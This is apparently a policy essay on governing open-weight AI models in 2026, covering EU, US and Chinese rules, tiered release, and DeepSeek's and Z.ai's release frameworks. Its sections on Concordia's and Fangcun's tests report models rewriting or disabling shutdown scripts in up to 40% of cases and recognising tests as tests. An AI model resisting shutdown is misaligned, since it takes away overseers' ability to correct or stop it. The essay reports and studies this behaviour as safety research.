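Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models offered in the EU, including foreign ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation that regulators and business customers can otherwise demand. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that makes large companies seek separate permission does not qualify as free and open-source. Llama 2's licence fails for that reason, and GLM-5.3's probably does too.

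The exemption ends if a model poses a systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to affect the whole European market or public safety. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta used nearly four times that threshold for the largest Llama 3.1 model, while DeepSeek used less than half the threshold for V3 and R1 together.

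Like California's vetoed SB 1047, the EU's rules use a training-compute threshold. The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high, but DeepSeek's efficient training still fell below it. The Commission can designate a model that is under the threshold, but the weights may already be public by the time officials learn how capable it is. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but if the weights have been published, this would remove only the official copy.

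### American support for open weights

The NTIA's 2024 advice to monitor open models before restricting them had little lasting effect. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of some closed models' weights. *The open-weight paradox* points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public, on the reasoning that a government cannot usefully control the export of a file anyone can download. But the exclusion also let labs avoid the control by publishing their weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

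Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, went further in favour of openness. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing. It described open models as strategically valuable because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards. It also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but did not make release conditional on the results.

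After Mythos Preview, the administration took more interest in testing before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 addressed catastrophic risks from AI, and on 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to review a voluntary framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework would focus on the best closed American models and exempt open ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open models made by American companies. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check either account.

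If the reports are right, the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced an open model nearly as good at building exploits as the closed one that had alarmed Washington. Open releases also need testing the most because they cannot be undone. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed with the July letter that banning open models was a terrible idea, but denied that they should therefore be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

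The administration continued to cooperate with industry. On 29 September it announced a second executive order and an accord with six frontier developers. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, described this as a choice to work with companies rather than regulate them. A new task force followed, and Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations soon advised it to make open-weight security one of its priorities.

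Some members of Congress want binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government testers inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Only a power to stop a release in advance could work for open weights, and while it would bind Amazon or OpenAI, a Chinese lab could ignore it.

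### China's mixture of openness and control

The Chinese government also encourages open models. Its plans for spreading AI through the economy, published in 2025, promote open-source development, and officials offer open models to other countries as an alternative to American services. But it closely controls what AI services may tell the Chinese public.

The main rules, in force since August 2023, forbid generated content from threatening state power or national unity and require it to reflect "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the public. A technical standard from 2024 calls for developers to prepare questions that a model should refuse, including political ones. The model should refuse at least 95% of these and answer nearly all of another set, so a developer cannot pass by making it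 refuse everything.

These rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They do not cover research, a company's internal use or people abroad who run downloaded weights. A lab can therefore comply by filtering its own service and still publish a model that does little to resist misuse elsewhere, as DeepSeek did with R1. A separate government-backed safety framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is advisory.

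On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

Like the Biden rule, the exemption reflects the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. But if a lab needs even a simplified licence before publishing a listed technology, Beijing could stop a dangerous new model before its release, and Washington has no equivalent checkpoint for its own open models. It is unclear whether Chinese officials would use this power for safety. They might just as easily use it to keep a strategic advantage or to punish a lab that had displeased them.

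### Whether one country's restraint reduces risk

Limiting a country's own labs keeps an ability from attackers only until a lab somewhere else publishes it:

> time gained = date another lab publishes an equally capable model − date the restricted lab would have published its own

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview made people who rely on open weights wait a little under five months for a comparable model, because no other lab had published anything as good. A ban on American open-weight releases in late 2026 would have caused almost no delay, because the best open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot was well ahead of any American one, and attackers would have downloaded it instead.

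Such a ban would also have drawbacks. Just Security published an argument that ending American open-weight development would move the world's users to Chinese models without slowing China. Users were already moving, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) called Chinese labs the global default for open weights. If the weaknesses CAISI found in 2025 and 2026 persist, a hospital limited to Chinese models might end up with an agent that is easier to hijack.

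A US ban on using Chinese models would do no better. Criminals would ignore it, while law-abiding defenders would lose tools like the one Hugging Face used in July. By mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight lab on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Congress was instead advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

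But the argument that restraint is useless applies only to abilities that somebody else has already published or soon will, so a lab that is ahead of every open model cannot use it to justify publishing first. If each country's labs justify their releases by pointing to the other's, they recreate the "boiling frog" problem. A commentary in Lawfare also called it a fallacy that America must not regulate because China will not. China does regulate its labs heavily, which partly supports that objection, but mostly for reasons other than the ones that worry Amodei.

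Foreign competition does not excuse an open developer from testing either. A few weeks of tests before publication would hardly change America's position against China, and defenders would learn from the results what to expect from the next comparable model, wherever it came from.

A country can also influence foreign labs by limiting what they can buy or copy. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips to stop Chinese companies from renting them in third countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China and Russia would have to identify their end users. Such controls may delay the next strong open model, but they can't affect existing models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese labs have also repeatedly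 trained good models with fewer or weaker chips.

### Duties on hosting platforms

Governments could regulate the companies between the developer and the user. They could require a site such as Hugging Face to check powerful models before listing them and to remove versions built for crime. They could require companies that rent out computing power or sell access to hosted models to identify customers and watch for attacks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. Unlike limits on a country's own labs, these rules would cover foreign models as well as domestic ones.

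The evidence on deepfake models at Civitai supports this approach for casual misuse. But the duties should be narrow, because a host liable for everything a model might do would probably delete useful models too. Lawfare mentioned the much broader idea of making companies liable simply for hosting Chinese models.

Skilled attackers can avoid hosts that monitor them. They can get weights from file-sharing networks or from a site in another country, and they need only about twenty data-centre chips to run even the largest open model. Regulators trying to catch the training of new models can look for customers who rent thousands of chips. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was trained on 2,048. A rule that covered customers renting twenty would apply to a huge number of ordinary businesses and still miss anyone who owned the hardware.

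### Tiered release

Another answer is to match how a model is released to what it can do. Developers could offer a weak model for public download immediately. They would give a stronger one first to vetted defenders and then to API customers, and publish its weights only if tests showed an acceptable risk. Just Security published a similar proposal to judge open models one by one, partly because general export controls would require developers to identify every recipient, and the models would then no longer be open.

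A tiered system fits the evidence better than treating all open models alike, since most are harmless and a few could be very dangerous. Some low-cost labs have since written such tiers into their own policies. But it is hard to decide which tier a model belongs in. Computing power is easy to measure, but using it led to DeepSeek's models being misclassified. Ability is the right measure, but tests can miss it. Japan's institute first found almost no exploit-building skill in GLM-5.3 because of the institute's own software settings. A tiered system therefore needs several independent testers and a wide margin for error.

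### International agreement

Only an agreement that included both the United States and China could deal with the whole problem. Amodei acknowledged that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also proposed new standards, along with technical safeguards and better preparation by society.

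An agreement on open weights would be unusually easy to monitor in one respect, because neither government could publish a forbidden model in secret and few labs can train one near the frontier. Governments could start with a short list of dangerous abilities in biology and agree to exchange test methods before the release of any model that might have them.

The prospects for an international agreement to restrict open-weight releases looked poor in 2026. At a summit in India in February, American officials called for the "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United Nations opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the United States and China as moving apart. Even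 if both countries joined an agreement, a violation would become visible only when it was too late to undo, and one capable lab in a third country could defeat the agreement. Members would need to agree in advance on penalties severe enough to deter the first prohibited release.

### Paying for defence

Stronger defences help no matter who publishes the weights, and they also protect against stolen or jailbroken closed models. OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk and asked for a global surge of work while defenders still had time. Neither the July letter nor Brockman's post proposed that AI companies pay for repairs at organisations that can't afford them, although the money would do most good there. The July letter asked for public investment in computing, datasets, tools and evaluations.

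Spending on defence works best against software flaws, which maintainers can patch, but it takes time to have an effect. Volunteer projects can't add reviewers quickly, defenders have had only a few months to prepare for hacking, and defences against disease take even longer to build. A government that relied on defence alone would have to start long before an open-weight model became dangerous, and would need some way to delay the model if it arrived before the defences were ready.

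## November and December 2026: Z.ai and DeepSeek write conditions for release

While governments argued over open weights, two of the low-cost labs began to write their own rules. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework for deciding when a developer should release a powerful model's weights. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy for its own models. It said it would keep releasing weights, but for the first time set conditions for holding a model back.

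### Four factors

The framework, by Tse and colleagues, covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous area. It gives developers four factors to weigh:

| Factor | What the developer assesses | What changes once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, with nobody watching |
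| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without its safeguards | The developer has to consider the most an attacker could get out of it by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders get the model too |

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb.

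Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four groups: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like a lab's own. A developer can't assess these groups separately, because once a professional team strips out a model's safeguards and posts the result, even the least skilled users have a model that only the team could have made.

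### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

A host's filters and account bans reduce the risk from a closed model, but they no longer apply once the developer publishes the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a society can absorb 20 successful attacks a year and that a model without safeguards would make 100 possible. If the host stops 90% of them, 10 remain and the hosted model is acceptable. Publishing the same weights would allow all 100. At that rate, the host could safely offer a model up to ten times as dangerous as one whose weights it could safely publish.

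The framework contains no such numbers. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four factors together, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same test results. Resilience is the hardest factor to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same ability can be acceptable in one society and not in another, but a public download reaches every society. A cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared one, and the framework does not specify whether developers should do so.

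They also suggest that thresholds for open models could rise over time if outside researchers find and fix enough problems. That makes more sense for flaws in software than for flaws in a model that people have already downloaded.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The developer uses this judgment to place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
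| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights with normal documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take protective measures | Releases in stages, limits downloads to approved people, or offers an API while it decides about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" for some type of harm | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

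The yellow zone is the most difficult because the controls developers normally use at this level of risk no longer apply once the weights are released. A staged release that ends in a public download therefore reduces risk only if testers learn something or defenders fix something between stages.

Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's own announcement of 14 August, two weeks before the promised release date, so it can show what Z.ai planned, but not whether Z.ai finished the evaluations or what they found. Under the framework, the remaining risk also depends largely on whether safety training lasts, and outside testers easily got past the safeguards in GLM-5.3's published weights.

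If a model moves into the red zone after release, the framework can offer only responses by hosting sites and defenders. It also advises developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up.

### The missing risk

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they borrow from an earlier framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do cover loss of control.

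They are right that the evidence is limited, but the omission is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They set lower thresholds for misuse because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a published model. That reasoning applies equally to a model that acts against its user's wishes.

### Concordia's shutdown test

Concordia did test for loss of control when DeepSeek hired it to assess the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in late November, more than three months after that version's date. Concordia ran the model through its API, with and without added system-level safeguards, and compared it with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

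In one set of tests, the model could change a script that would shut it down. It rewrote the script in 12% of the relevant cases with guardrails and 40% without them, and the 40% figure is the better guide to an open release.

Neither figure reliably estimates how the model would behave in ordinary use. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, which could have made it more or less likely to resist. The model also showed little ability to copy itself or act secretly over long periods, so its resistance did not mean it could escape.

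A second group got a similar result from a different DeepSeek model. Fangcun AI, which took no money from DeepSeek, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. Fangcun's researchers thought the model was putting finishing its task ahead of caution. The drop to 2% supports that explanation over a fixed aim of staying switched on. It also means that one instruction could prevent most cases, though a careless operator might not think to give it.

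Concordia also found that V4 Pro was safer than its predecessor and that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. But jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of those points.

DeepSeek agreed on Concordia's fee in advance and could not review or veto the findings, which makes the unflattering ones more credible. But Concordia also wrote the framework with Z.ai, tested Z.ai's model as a comparison, and helped write the red lines that DeepSeek's policy refers to, so other testers should repeat the work. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) mentions one partial check, in which the American research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle.

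The test also fell short of Concordia's own advice. Tse and colleagues call for auditors to have full access to a model's weights, and they consider adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. Concordia tested through an API, without full access to the weights, and did no adversarial fine-tuning.

### How DeepSeek's policy works

A week after that report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Unlike Tse and colleagues, DeepSeek treats loss of control as a risk to check before an open release.

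The process starts with the release channel. DeepSeek will approve a hosted service and a public download separately, so approval to sell access to a model does not include approval to release its weights.

The company then tests what the model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second test by distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. For a public download, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that run on its servers. 程 lists this test as a condition for the middle level only, but 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that it applies to every open-weight candidate.

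Next, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with a set of frontier models. It gives the model a level in each risk area instead of a single level, because a model that is average overall may lead in one dangerous area.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
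| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | An analysis of how close the model comes to a red line; protective measures, preferably ones that last after release; a decision on whether to release in stages; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

For each type of harm, DeepSeek's staff must also record its severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, how much risk the release adds by itself, and how much it adds to the accumulated risk. If they judge the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

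This goes well beyond what DeepSeek did with R1. But the levels depend on a model's abilities, so a worrying tendency does not raise them. Based on Concordia's results, the August V4 Pro would probably be L1 in every area, including loss of control, even though it rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases. DeepSeek's staff could still object during the standard assessment, but the policy would not require them to send the model to the committee.

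### Which level GLM-5.3 would get

DeepSeek's policy doesn't apply to Z.ai, but GLM-5.3 is a useful model to try it on because so many people have tested its hacking ability. It clearly wasn't L1 when it came out. On the exploit-building test ExploitBench, it scored about 54%, compared with 32% for Kimi K3, until then the strongest open-weight model on that test. Whether it was L2 or L3 depends on the test and the closed models chosen for comparison:

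| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | Claude Fable 5 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% | L3 |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 15% | Fable 5 28%, GPT-5.6 Sol 34% | L2 |
| ExploitBench, in Japan's tests | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 32.6% | L3, if Opus 4.8 counts as a frontier model |

A developer that wanted to publish could choose ExploitGym and point out that attackers need working exploits. A more cautious developer could choose CyberGym, since an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it. Both arguments are reasonable. The CyberGym lead is under one percentage point, so someone would also have to decide how close to the frontier counts as having "reached" it.

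A lab could avoid choosing the convenient answer simply by running several tests for each area and using the highest level that any of them gives. By that rule, GLM-5.3 was L3 for hacking, and if DeepSeek had built the model, it would have had to document a safety margin before publishing the weights. At L2, DeepSeek would still have had to do the red-line analysis, but the analysis would not have had to show a safety margin.

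### How other labs' releases move the line

The boundary between L1 and L2 is the ability of the strongest open-weight model, so every lab that publishes a better one raises it for DeepSeek. Imagine a DeepSeek model that scored 30% on ExploitBench in the summer of 2026. (The scores below come from different testers, so they are approximate.)

| Date in 2026 | Strongest open-weight model on this test | Its score | Level of the imaginary model |
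|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | GLM-5.2 | 24% | L2 |
| From 27 July | Kimi K3 | 32% | L1 |
| From late August | GLM-5.3 | 54% | L1 |

On 27 July the model would have stopped needing a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, even though it had not changed and the software it could attack might still have been vulnerable. By the end of August, even a model that scored 50% could have counted as L1. The least cautious lab with a strong model effectively sets the limit for everyone who uses a rule like this. If several labs adopted the rule, each could also raise the others' limit by approving an L2 release.

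The boundary with L3 also moves, because closed developers keep improving their models. A model that reaches the frontier in August may be only L2 by December. Delaying its release would therefore lower its level even if defenders had not used the time to prepare.

A good argument for the L1 rule is that withholding a model achieves little when people can already download a better one. But a weaker model can still add risk if it is cheaper or easier to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as GLM-5.2 in the UK institute's simulated network attack, but an attacker could make nearly 40 attempts with it for the price of one with GLM-5.2. A comparison of ability alone would not account for this lower price, or for the ease of running a small model on a home computer.

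DeepSeek's policy has two partial remedies. Staff must record what a release adds to the accumulated risk, but this does not limit the increase. The red lines are more promising because, in principle, they describe outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other labs publish. But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, so as the L1 boundary rises, increasingly capable models are exempt. Requiring the analysis for every model above a fixed level of ability would close most of the gap.

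### What binds the labs and who can check

| | Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Advice to all developers | Internal company rules |
| Who decides | The developer | DeepSeek, through its ethics committee at L2 and L3 |
| Outside checks | Recommends audits with full access to the weights | Committee may invite outside experts |
| What the public sees | Recommends model cards, technical reports and test data | A model card with a summary of results and the reasons for release |
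| Left to judgment | Whether the danger exceeds society's resilience | How large a safety margin is enough |

Neither document gives an outsider the power to stop a release. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework. The company could presumably rewrite it at any time. 刘 doubts that voluntary promises like this will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

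The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists their teams as management, security, legal, policy, models, products and operations. Several of these teams have an interest in releasing the model. DeepSeek separates the people who test a model from those who manage its release, which should make it harder to pressure the testers. But the committee consults outside experts only when it thinks this necessary. Permanent outside members with a vote would be a much stronger check.

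The model card is the most useful commitment because it makes DeepSeek give its reasons in public. Each card must confirm that the company assessed the model, name the risk areas, and summarise the results, including those from outside testers. However, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. At L3, where a mistake would do the most harm, the public might learn that a margin existed without being able to check it. 程 also describes measuring that margin as an unsolved problem.

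程 reports that DeepSeek has also promised that its licence and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy. DeepSeek mostly publishes its weights under the permissive MIT licence, so it would have to change the licence or add separate terms.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax

*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* repeats the claim that the policy is China's first frontier-risk policy written specifically for open weights. If that is true, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax had published nothing equivalent by early December.

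Moonshot's absence matters most because its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model at the time, so its decisions largely determine what DeepSeek can publish as L1. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, an outside check that DeepSeek's policy does not require. But Moonshot has not said what result would have made it cancel the release.

Alibaba and MiniMax also continued to release models. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek's announcement, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released Qwen4-35B-A3B as an open model and that MiniMax had launched its M4. If the "35B" in the Qwen model's name means 35 billion weights, as it usually does, the model is small enough to run on a good home computer. Such models are probably harmless for now, but rules that apply only to the strongest model would barely cover them.

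Outside testing has spread beyond the low-cost labs. Stan reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, worked with Fangcun and another safety firm to test its Hy4 model before release.

### Whether this is a change in behaviour

DeepSeek has become more open about safety. In 2025 it reportedly evaluated frontier risks but published neither the results nor the scope, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. A year later it paid for a test it could not censor, and the result embarrassed it. Its willingness to do this is better evidence of a new norm than the policy itself.

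The policy has barely constrained DeepSeek so far. If the August V4 Pro was L1 in every area, DeepSeek could have published it under the new rules with no extra conditions. A lab whose models trail the best open-weight models can promise to be careful with frontier models without giving anything up. Z.ai had more to lose when it delayed GLM-5.3, but it wrote the framework afterwards and used its own release as an example of good practice.

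Both labs also had other reasons to write rules. DeepSeek's title uses "systemic risk", a term also used in the EU's AI Act, so DeepSeek may have been preparing for European regulators. Leading American labs were also making announcements in the same weeks. 刘 reports that OpenAI described pausing the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. Rules that a lab adopts to imitate others or satisfy regulators can still reduce risk, but the lab may drop them when the pressure eases.

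The strongest evidence that these conditions affect releases would be a low-cost lab withholding the weights of a model that would have beaten every open rival, and losing users because of it. A delay for repairs or an outside test would be weaker evidence. DeepSeek's policy would also be more credible if the company named the comparison models and tests for each risk area before it knew the scores, and let outsiders fine-tune the model before publication to reproduce the worst-case results. If DeepSeek instead rated every new model L1 on tests it had chosen itself, the policy would have affected its documentation more than its release decisions.

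Kimi K3.1 Pro has set a high bar, so DeepSeek could go some time without producing an L2 model for hacking. When it does, the model card will be the first public evidence of how the committee uses its power to refuse.
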